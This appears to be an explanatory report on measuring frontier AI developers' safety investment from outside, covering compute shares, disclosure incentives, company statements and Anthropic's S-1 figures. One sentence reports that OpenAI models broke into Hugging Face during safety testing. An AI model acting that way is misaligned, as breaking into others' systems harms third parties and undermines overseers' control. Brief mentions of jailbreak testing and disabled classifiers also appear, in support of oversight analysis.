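# Measuring AI developers' safety investment from outside: methods and limits

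## What safety investment is and what outsiders can observe

Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that an AI developer devotes to making its systems safe. Most interest is in the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety work can include researching how to keep models under human control, testing for dangerous abilities before a release, filtering out misuse, and enforcing the rules of use. Some counts include all of this and others only the research. Developers publish few figures for any of it, and outsiders can check almost none of them.

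People usually report the result as a safety share, which is safety investment divided by a total such as all staff or all spending. Readers can't interpret the share unless they know which total was used.

### Who wants the number

In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was giving (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024).

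European regulators have a stronger legal basis for asking about safety resources. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires them to give their risk managers human, financial and computational resources, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requests for information, start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). To judge whether a developer's risk management resources are adequate, officials need some figure for them.

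Other proposals would regulate the division of computing power itself. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a regulator who wants more safety research and must decide whether to take the computing power for it from customers or from capability research, which is work that makes models more powerful. The model starts from an assumed split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Under Gan's main assumptions, the computing power should come from customers, but if capability research takes more than about 64%, it should come from capability research instead. An error in the measured split could therefore reverse the advice.

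For investors, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on developers' safety claims, lists more confident investment among the expected benefits. A job-seeker choosing between two safety teams may care most about how much computing power each researcher gets. A grant-maker trying to fund what companies neglect needs absolute amounts, since 5% of a very large budget can exceed everything that charities spend on the same problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) says the company reports how it allocates its computing power to give the public, third parties and governments better visibility.

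### Money, people and compute

Money is the broadest measure because it can include both salaries and machines. It counts staff at their loaded cost, which is the full yearly cost of employing them, including salary, stock and overheads. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a comparable ratio for research and development (R&D), which divides spending on computing power for R&D by all R&D spending, including labour. It rates this ratio as highly feasible to collect, since organisations already track R&D spending for budgets and tax. Safety has no such ready-made accounting category. When the research organisation Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, it used the categories of R&D computing, other computing, staffing and everything else. For Anthropic, it could not separate out even staffing.

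Safety staff are hard to count. An engineer who spends one day a week on safety tests counts as either one person or none in a headcount, but as a fifth of a person in a count of full-time equivalents. Counts also differ in whether they include staff who review misuse, write usage policies or protect the company's computers from intruders.

Compute is computing power, counted in chip-hours or in what those hours cost. Chips differ in speed, so Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose converting them all to one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Their proposal is for developers to publish regularly how they divide their compute. It separates several uses:

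- R&D compute goes into developing models, through experiments and training. Dean and Larsen split it into capabilities and non-capabilities work.
- Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. External inference serves customers, and internal inference serves the developer's own staff and systems.
- Safeguard classifiers are smaller models that check a main model's inputs or outputs for misuse.
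- Idle compute is spare, broken or not yet in service.

In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, non-capabilities R&D takes 4% of all compute and safeguard classifiers take another 4%. Counting the classifiers as safety investment doubles the apparent safety share from 4% to 8%.

A developer's total compute can be uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic models that customers use through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company runs the chips and shares the revenue, and it is debatable whether that capacity belongs in the developer's total. For Google DeepMind, it is hard to tell how much of the compute supports Google's ordinary business.

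### Numerator, denominator and period

Every safety share needs a numerator (what counts as safety), a denominator (the total it is divided by) and a period. An invented example shows how much the share depends on the first two.

Imagine a lab with 4,000 staff, of whom 1,500 are technical. Of the technical staff, 150 are safety researchers. Another 150 employees work on misuse and policy enforcement. The lab spends $10bn a year on compute, including $5bn for R&D. Safety research uses $0.3bn of that R&D compute, and safeguard classifiers use $0.4bn outside it. The same books support all of these statements:

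- "We spend 3% on safety": safety research compute over all compute ($0.3bn of $10bn).
- "3.75%": safety researchers over all staff (150 of 4,000).
- "6%": safety research compute over R&D compute ($0.3bn of $5bn).
- "7%": safety research and classifier compute over all compute ($0.7bn of $10bn).
- "7.5%": safety researchers plus misuse and policy staff, over all staff (300 of 4,000).
- "10%": safety researchers over technical staff (150 of 1,500).

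None of these figures is wrong. A critic can quote 3% and the lab's recruiters 10%, and both can support their figures with records. But it would be a mistake to divide the $0.7bn by the $5bn of R&D compute to get 14%, because the classifiers run on customer traffic and the $5bn doesn't include their cost.

Calculating safety's share of a lab's spending would require counting salaries as well as compute. If each of the 150 safety researchers cost $1m, including benefits and overheads, together they would cost $0.15bn, half as much as the compute they use. A headcount would miss that compute, which is the larger part of the lab's spending on safety research.

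The period matters because these companies grow quickly. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured up to that date, to be used over four years. In their letter, the senators shortened this to 20% of its computing resources. NDTV reported the company's reply in much the same words, adding only "over multiple years". Both versions leave out that the promise covered only compute already secured, which makes a large difference when the total is rising. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Gan. If a developer's stock of chips grew at that pace, a fifth of today's stock would be a twentieth of the total a year later.

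A share measured over a short period may not be typical. Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute covers a single week in July 2026, and one large training run starting or ending in such a week could change the share. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would at least show readers how much the figure varies.

### Why the numerator is open to dispute

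Dual-purpose work makes a model both safer and more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions closely makes it less likely to do something harmful that nobody asked for, and also makes it a better product. Suppose the invented lab spends another $0.5bn of its R&D compute on such training. The safety share of R&D compute stays at 6% if none of this training is counted, but rises to 11% if half is counted and 16% if all of it is. Outsiders can't use chip-hour records to settle which figure is right, because the disagreement is about what the work is for. This ambiguity also lets a lab raise its reported figure by relabelling work it was already doing as safety work.

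Dean and Larsen count any compute that has a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. This rule suits their purpose of letting outsiders verify a slowdown in AI development, but it gives a low estimate of how much effort goes into safety.

### Validity, reliability and bias

A measure is valid if it captures what people mean by it. Safety research's share of compute does not represent the whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Anthropic itself gave this caution in figures covered by IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). At the invented lab, safety researchers are 10% of technical staff and use 6% of R&D compute, or $2m each against an average of $3.3m for all technical staff. These figures are equally consistent with a safety team that cannot get the chips it asks for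 and one whose experiments are small. Only someone who knows about the team's refused requests could tell which is the case.

Safety investment is also an input, so a large figure does not show that a model is safe. For example, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. Results also may not grow in proportion to spending. Under the assumptions of Gan's model, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

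A measure is reliable if a second person using the same records and rules would get the same answer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, make this a condition for any workable definition: reasonable experts should largely agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps capabilities. They point out that a rule calling everything an AI company does a capabilities activity would pass this test. Everyone applying that rule would agree, and every company would have a safety share of zero, so agreement between measurers is no evidence that they have measured the right thing.

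Systematic bias is error that leans one way, so collecting more data does not cancel it out. Westover and Sheffield deliberately accept some of it because they would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else. That choice lowers a measure of safety effort. But their non-capabilities class can also include narrow product development, which has little to do with safety, so anyone who reads the whole class as safety work will overstate safety effort. Nobody can tell which error is larger at a given company until someone lists the projects, and Dean and Larsen would have each disclosure describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects.

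### What each kind of evidence observes

In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) listed the amount of compute and its split between training and inference among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Outsiders may therefore be able to measure total compute, the denominator of a safety share, now or soon, but they usually have to rely on the company or guess for the numerator, the compute used for safety research.

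Most estimates start from something observed and infer the quantity of interest in one or more steps. For example, OpenAI disclosed the total electric power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* used that figure to infer a chip count equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Neither figure shows how the chips were used.

Publication counts require more inference. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on the website fi-le.net, collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, then used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The method observes only titles and dates. It infers the subject of each work from its title, and the direction of a company's research from what the company chose to publish. The author identifies the main fault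 as counting blog posts and indexed papers equally, even though they are different things.

The table sets out the same distinctions for the main kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it observes directly | What it has to infer | Who controls the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements | The published figure or promise | What the company counted as safety, and whether the figure is right | The company |
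| Financial filings and investor reports | Spending in broad accounting categories | The safety part of each category | The company, within securities law; for leaked figures, also the source and the news outlet |
| Data-centre and chip estimates | Power capacity, sites, some chip purchases | The number of chips in use, and what they are used for | The company, its cloud providers and its suppliers |
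| Staff profiles and job advertisements | Job titles, employers, dates, open posts | Time spent on safety, and staff who have no public profile | Employees for profiles, the company for advertisements |
| Publication counts | Titles, authors, dates | Effort behind each publication, and all unpublished work | The company, which decides what to release |
| Accounts from departing employees | What one person saw and chose to tell | Whether it was typical, and whether it is still true | The former employee, within any confidentiality agreement |
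| Staff surveys | The answers of those who replied | The views of those who did not | The respondents and the survey's organisers |
| Leaked documents and court records | Figures and messages written for internal use | The context, and what the missing documents contain | The leaker, or the court and the parties |

Companies sometimes share control over what outsiders see. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending draws on reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, which included the company's own "optimistic" projections for 2025. Anthropic made those projections, and the outlet chose which of them to print. A company's own report is under its control alone. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers the company's progress towards its charter, and in the foreword its co-founder Daniela Amodei writes, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." But Anthropic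 chose both the definition of success used in the report and the evidence that it is succeeding.

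## Figures and promises that companies publish

Company statements are the easiest evidence about safety investment to collect, but some are much easier to check than others. Outsiders can see when a company misses a promised deadline, but a general statement about openness commits it to nothing specific. They can also compare a dated figure with later figures or with what employees remember. If the company explains how it calculated the figure, anyone with access to the records can repeat the count.

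### Professions and promises

OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that the company wants "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Hannah Ritchie of the research site Our World in Data quotes both in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) and notes that companies can easily delay acting on such promises, for instance by saying that a new reporting system takes time to set up. As a test, Ritchie suggests that they publish the compute used to train each model, which they already know and so could not use that excuse to withhold. These figures would not reveal safety investment, but they would supply part of the total needed to calculate safety's share.

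Anthropic's plans for testing its safeguards include a promise that is much easier to check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) in its defences against chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. A report comparing the two sets of findings would show whether it had. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. It keeps the original wording in a public archive, so readers can compare the result with the goal.

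Even so, Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal specified a result but not the resources to be used. A few people with a good idea or a large team with thousands of chips could have met it. OpenAI did specify a resource in 2023, when it promised a fifth of its secured compute, but outsiders could not check the total or how much the safety teams received.

### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published internal measurements of how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. It estimated that safety research used about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July.

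IT之家 reported that Anthropic excluded dual-purpose work from its safety total, along with the separate compute that runs its safeguard classifiers. The company called the resulting estimate conservative, and it is conservative compared with one based on a broader definition of safety.

The 6% is also a share of R&D compute only. Converting it to a share of all compute requires knowing how much of the total goes to R&D. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, capabilities R&D takes 64% of all compute and non-capabilities R&D takes 4%, so the non-capabilities part is about 6% of R&D compute. If Anthropic divided its compute the same way, its safety research would take about 4% of all its compute.

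Anthropic explained more fully how it measured another of its September figures, the share of its R&D done by AI. It drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Its model Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the degree of automation. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This explanation lets critics challenge particular steps, such as using Claude to grade Claude's own role. They can't examine the 6% figure in the same way without seeing which projects Anthropic classified as safety and which as capabilities.

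Anthropic warned that compute is a poor guide to safety effort. It described the metrics as prototypes and said that comparisons between labs would need common methods and independent verification. It presents the figures as a snapshot and expects them to change if developers coordinate to slow AI development. The company plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such metrics, with access to internal data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

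Anthropic also had a policy reason to publish. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the disclosure came days after Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown, and that it filled in details of his plan. Anthropic described compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI R&D, and therefore a possible means of slowing it. A low safety share does not hurt the case for a slowdown and may help it, since it suggests that competing companies will not spend much more on safety unless they all agree to.

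### Two versions of the 12%

Anthropic published another figure alongside the 6%, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. IT之家 wrote that safety research took about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D, the R&D work that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the 12% as AI-driven R&D's share of all AI R&D compute. The 12% is a measure of safety research only on IT之家's reading, which makes it twice the better-known 6%.

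Both versions are arithmetically possible. If safety research is 6% of all R&D compute and 12% of the AI-driven part, then the AI-driven part is at most half of the total. EconoTimes says Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents, and its version would give each policy a matching figure. But IT之家 published within a day of the disclosure and describes the counting rules in more detail. Only Anthropic's own wording can settle which version is right, and the 12% should not appear in any comparison of safety shares until someone has checked it against that wording.

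Both outlets give the same number and dates, and differ only on what Anthropic divided by what. A reporter can easily reverse a phrase such as "the share of AI-driven work in R&D compute", especially when translating it, and the reversed phrase looks just as plausible. The period can also change, as in EconoTimes' article, which gives the dates as 13 to 20 July under a headline that says "in July", implying the whole month.

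### OpenAI's 20%

In August 2026 OpenAI said that a new monitoring system it had started running for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company said it would not bill customers for this.

The announcement followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework.

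The two companies' percentages measure different things:

| | Anthropic's 6% | OpenAI's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| What the company counted | Safety research | A monitoring system |
| What it divided by | All AI R&D compute | The compute cost of the work that the system monitors |
| Is the safety compute part of the denominator? | Yes | No |
| Time | 13 to 20 July 2026 | Reported in August 2026, for a system then in use |

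Converting OpenAI's figure into a share of its total compute requires knowing how much work the system covers. Suppose OpenAI used 100 units of compute before the monitoring began. If the system covers work that takes 10 of those units, the monitoring adds 2 more, or about 2% of the new total. The share rises to about 9% if the system covers half of the work and about 17% if it covers everything. Anthropic's 6% falls inside that range, so the two percentages do not show which company devotes more of its compute to safety.

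The two figures may not cover any of the same work. Monitoring a model while it works is more like the safeguard classifiers that Anthropic left out than the research it counted. A company could therefore have a high figure by one measure and a low one by the other. OpenAI's 20% is also unrelated to the 20% it promised in 2023, though readers could easily confuse the two.

Constantin reported that OpenAI also stopped reinforcement-learning training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Neither kind of percentage would capture this step well. Delaying a product for safety reasons can cost a company a great deal, but a count of safety compute would not include that cost. The delay could still raise the safety share. Suppose a company devotes 6 of every 100 units of R&D compute to safety, then pauses training that was using 30. If those chips stand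 idle and the company leaves idle time out of the total, the safety share rises from 6% to almost 9%, even though the safety teams' work has not changed.

### Reports that need not contain a budget

Readers might look for a safety budget in Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report because the company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a public purpose written into its charter. The charter it registered in Delaware in 2021 gave that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for the improvement of humanity, but specified no amount of money, staff or compute for it.

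Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report to their stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit, but directors choose the objectives and the measures of success. A report can therefore describe a company's progress at length and meet the legal requirement without giving its total spending on safety. A US charity, by contrast, must file a public tax return each year showing its spending.

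More detailed accounts of spending do not necessarily list safety separately. Epoch AI's spending breakdown for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, has no safety category, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of spending goes to safety at any of the three.

### When silence is bad news

Developers publish few figures on safety investment. Economists have a well-known argument for assuming that the silent ones have something to hide. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made it in separate papers in 1981, Grossman's about sellers who know the quality of their products and Milgrom's about how people interpret good and bad news. They argued that if a firm can prove what it knows at no cost, buyers will assume the worst if it stays silent, so nearly every firm will reveal what it knows.

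In an invented example, five developers devote 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of their compute to safety. The public knows these five figures but not which developer each belongs to, and every developer wants the public to think its share is high.

1. If nobody publishes, the public assumes that each developer is at the average, 6%. The developers at 8% and 10% look worse than they are, so they publish.
2. The three silent developers now average 4%. The one at 6% publishes.
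3. The last two average 3%, so the one at 4% publishes.
4. Only the developer at 2% is still silent, and everyone can work out its share.

Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on conditions that AI developers often do not meet.

**Disclosure can harm the developer that publishes.** Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that when publishing itself harms firms, those with middling or bad news can stay silent. Suppose publishing harms each of the five developers as much as looking 2.5 percentage points worse would. The developers at 8% and 10% still publish. The one at 6% does not, because silence makes it look like a 4% developer, only 2 points worse. The public then can't distinguish this average developer from the two that do least.

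Developers worry about helping their rivals. The evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions.

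A rival would learn little from the percentage of resources a developer spends on safety, so commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding that figure than for withholding the list of projects readers would need to judge it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests sharing the most sensitive metrics only with selected parties, such as governments and outside auditors. A developer that publishes nothing may therefore still be open with a regulator.

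**The firm may not have the number.** Ronald Dye argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that if the public thinks a firm may never have measured something, a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no news. Suppose that each of the five developers has an even chance of never having counted its safety compute. The public will then estimate a silent developer's share at about 5%, so developers that know their share is 2% or 4% will do better by saying nothing.

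Companies can plausibly say they don't know what share of their resources goes to safety, since safety has no ready-made accounting category. That excuse became less convincing in September 2026, when Anthropic published its methods so that other labs could use them, and not publishing a share has been somewhat more suspicious since then. Companies never had much of an excuse for withholding the compute used to train each model because, as Ritchie points out, they already have that number.

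**The audience may be unable to check the figures.** In the example, the developer at 2% can't claim to be at 10%. If it could, the developer that really is at 10% would gain little from publishing, and the process would never start. Real companies have nearly that much freedom, because outsiders can't inspect their records and each company chooses its own definition of safety. The invented lab in the previous section could truthfully quote anything from 3% to 10%. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that reports checked by outside auditors would let companies credibly show how they use their compute. If every company also used the same categories, one with a low safety share could no longer claim a high one.

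Different audiences may react differently to a high safety figure. A regulator may welcome a 20% overhead for monitoring, while an investor sees higher costs and a customer expects higher prices. OpenAI's assurance that it would not bill customers for monitoring suggests that it was considering their reaction. A company with several audiences may prefer not to publish its safety share, even if it is high.

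**The audience may not be suspicious enough of silence.** *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. One player could reveal a secret number or keep quiet, and gained if the other player guessed high. Players who kept quiet tended to have low numbers, but the guessers did not lower their guesses enough. Keeping quiet therefore benefited players more often than the theory predicts.

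If a company doesn't publish the share of its resources that it devotes to safety, that is weak evidence that the share is low. The evidence would be stronger if several developers published figures using the same definitions and an auditor confirmed them, because there would then be fewer innocent explanations for a company's refusal.

One disclosure can also prompt another even when no suspicion is involved. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, then published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that labs rarely share this kind of data and described the article as a response in kind. Both companies were looking for shared measures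 to help slow AI development, and other developers may not have that reason to publish.

### Reasons to believe a company's figure

Company figures deserve some weight because inventing a number is risky. Engineers who manage the chips would know it was wrong, and any of them could tell a journalist. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the public.

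These risks discourage outright lies more than selective truth. A figure such as "about 6%", based on the company's own definition of safety, would be hard to prove false in court, and a general claim of openness would be even harder. Detailed claims are riskier for the company because critics and former staff can contradict specific points, so a figure with dates and counting rules deserves more trust than a round number without them.

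Figures that embarrass a company are also more believable than flattering ones. Anthropic could have reported a higher safety share by counting dual-purpose work. Leaving it out is close to the rule that Westover and Sheffield recommend for slowing AI development, which is to treat doubtful work as capabilities. The low figure may therefore reflect what Anthropic wanted to measure as well as its candour, but a company that only wanted to look generous would not choose it.

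According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. The company also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The disclosure shows that the company will sometimes publish a number that makes its safeguards look bad, but that number does not measure safety investment.

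The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports, but in a commentary also titled *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he had come to value them, because Anthropic was revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. His approval holds only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can test that presumption only with evidence that the company did not select.

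## Budgets reconstructed from filings, investor reports and compute costs

Filings are the best starting point for estimating safety investment in dollars, because securities law requires much of what companies disclose in an S-1, whereas they choose what to put in a blog post. Filings give a developer's total spending fairly reliably. An outsider then has to break that total into smaller and smaller categories to isolate safety spending, with weaker evidence at each step.

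### From total spending to safety spending

The calculation usually has four steps:

1. Find total operating expenses for a period, from a filing or from figures that reporters got from investors.
2. Take out compute, and divide it between R&D and serving customers.
3. Estimate what the safety staff cost, as their number times their loaded cost.
4. Multiply R&D compute by the share that safety research uses, and add the result to the staff cost.

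Epoch AI's budget for Anthropic in 2025 covers the first two steps. The Information reported that Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2bn on revenue of $4.5bn, which implies expenses of $9.7bn. It also reported $4.1bn of spending on training models, which Epoch AI took as the cost of R&D compute. Anthropic's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 40%. The other 60% of revenue, or $2.7bn, therefore went on inference. That left $2.9bn for staff and everything else.

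Each step involves an assumption. The projected loss was before depreciation, so the total would leave out the declining value of any hardware Anthropic owned. "Training" might not include all the experiments researchers run. The cost of serving customers can include more than chips, such as customer support. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because the exact accounting is unclear from second-hand reports.

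Epoch AI could use the documents that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed on the stock market in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7bn | $314m | $312m |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, together with other costs | 15% | 23% |
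| Other | (included in staff) | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese documents had enough detail for Epoch AI to separate R&D compute from inference, so companies can disclose this split without obvious harm. R&D compute is the largest category at all three companies, so a small error in estimating safety's share of it can change the estimate of safety spending by a large amount.

### What Anthropic's S-1 discloses

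Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. The table below combines figures from several accounts of the two versions. Quarterly revenue and operating results come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and total operating expenses come from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The compute figures come from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The first-quarter row is the first half minus the second quarter.

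| 2026, in $bn | Revenue | Operating result | Operating expenses | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | -1.7 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | -0.6 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| Nine months | 33.2 | -1.3 | 34.5 | 18.8 |

The third-quarter statements are unaudited, and an S-1 can change until it takes effect, so estimates based on one should cite the version used. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, lists an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but still includes a warning that the information is incomplete.

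Even the first step, estimating total spending, can go badly wrong if it relies on net loss. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7bn and revenue of $16.3bn. Adding them suggests that it spent $97bn, but its operating expenses were $17bn. Most of the net loss was a $72.4bn charge that involved no spending on chips or salaries. It reflected changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, whose cost on paper rises with the company's value.

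The most useful line for estimating safety investment is "compute and infrastructure", which made up a little over half of operating expenses in each quarter. Sacra points out that it includes more than the cost of serving customers, so it can't be used to measure inference. It also can't be used to measure R&D compute, or R&D expense in the usual accounting sense, which includes researchers' pay as well as the chips they use.

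Epoch AI's 2025 method does not determine how Anthropic's 2026 compute spending was split between serving customers and R&D. If Anthropic's gross margin had still been 40%, serving customers would have cost 60% of second-quarter revenue, or $6.9bn. But the company spent only $5.6bn on all its compute, so the margin had almost certainly risen. If serving costs are all compute and the rest of the compute spending is all R&D, a third-quarter margin of 60% would leave $3.1bn for R&D, and a margin of 75% would leave $5.6bn. If safety research used 6% of that R&D compute spending, it cost between about $0.2bn and $0.3bn for the quarter, excluding salaries.

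### Commitments are not spending

Anthropic also disclosed how much it has promised to pay for compute. Rijo notes that the October filing left the overall total blank, so readers added up the parts themselves. Forlini arrived at $542bn to $567bn, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, at roughly $800bn. Both used the same document, so most of the gap must come from what they chose to count. In the November amendment, Anthropic gave a total of $895.4bn, including deals signed after September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150bn to $175bn in estimated compute payments.

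These sums are poor evidence of what Anthropic spends. Some of the contracts run for 20 years. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note on an investment firm's website, cites reports that $69.8bn falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and that $213.8bn is in arrangements that are conditional or can be terminated. Taking 6% of $895.4bn would give $54bn of "safety investment", but that figure would cover no defined period and would include capacity that Anthropic may never use.

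### Safety as prose

On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. It also describes a trust that can elect most of the board and whose trustees have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Rijo found that Anthropic had amended its risk factors to add that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules, which could raise costs.

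None of these passages gives an amount. EconoTimes lists infrastructure, operating costs, and hiring or retaining staff among the possible uses of the money raised. Safety work could fall under any of these without being listed separately.

Mowshowitz read the full S-1 and thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible, playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. If so, an S-1 may understate a company's commitment to safety, rather than overstate it as a blog post about safety might, because S-1s are written for investors, who see safety work as a cost.

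### Checking the leaks against the filing

Before October 2026, outsiders had to rely on press reports of figures that Anthropic had shared with investors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reconstructed an income statement from these reports and company announcements, and warned that none of it was audited. The leaked figures can now be checked against the filing.

The leaked revenue and profit figures for the first half of 2026 come from a Wall Street Journal story that R&D World summarised. Epoch AI cited a report on compute spending, and Mowshowitz cited Bloomberg's figures for the third quarter.

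| | Leaked or reported | Filed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter | $4.8bn | $4.7bn |
| Revenue, second quarter | $10.9bn (forecast) | $11.6bn |
| Operating profit, second quarter | $0.56bn (forecast) | $0.97bn |
| Operating expenses, second quarter | $10.3bn (implied by the forecast) | $10.6bn |
| Compute, second quarter | about $6bn | $5.6bn |
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.8bn | $17.0bn |
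| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 11% | 15% |

The forecast's revenue figures were close, but its profit figures were much less accurate. Profit is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in revenue and expenses can produce a large error in profit. An estimate of safety investment depends on expenses, and the forecast for those was only about 2% too low.

Epoch AI's budget for 2025 also matches reported spending fairly well. It implies that Anthropic spent $6.8bn on compute that year. According to Sacra, the company reported $4.4bn for the first nine months, which leaves $2.4bn for the last quarter, a plausible rise from about $2.0bn in the third. But this comparison tests only the compute total, so Epoch AI could still be wrong about the split between R&D and inference.

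The 2026 forecasts were too pessimistic, whereas people usually fear that leaks meant to please investors will be too optimistic. But a company can also please investors by promising less than it expects to deliver, and the choice of what to leak may matter more than the accuracy of the numbers. The news in the spring was that Anthropic expected its first profitable quarter. It made an operating loss again the next quarter, and Augment notes that the company had warned investors this might happen.

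### Costing compute from chips and power

When a developer publishes no accounts, an outsider can estimate its compute costs from the hardware it uses. For rented chips, the estimate is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an hourly price.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute in two ways. The first converts the data-centre capacity OpenAI disclosed into an equivalent number of H100s, using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of old and new ones. This gives 100,000 H100s for the end of 2023 (from 0.2 gigawatts, or GW), 400,000 for the end of 2024 (0.6 GW) and 1.7 million for the end of 2025 (1.9 GW). As a check, Epoch AI combined media reports that OpenAI had spent $16bn on cloud compute in 2025 with plausible hourly prices, and got a broadly similar result.

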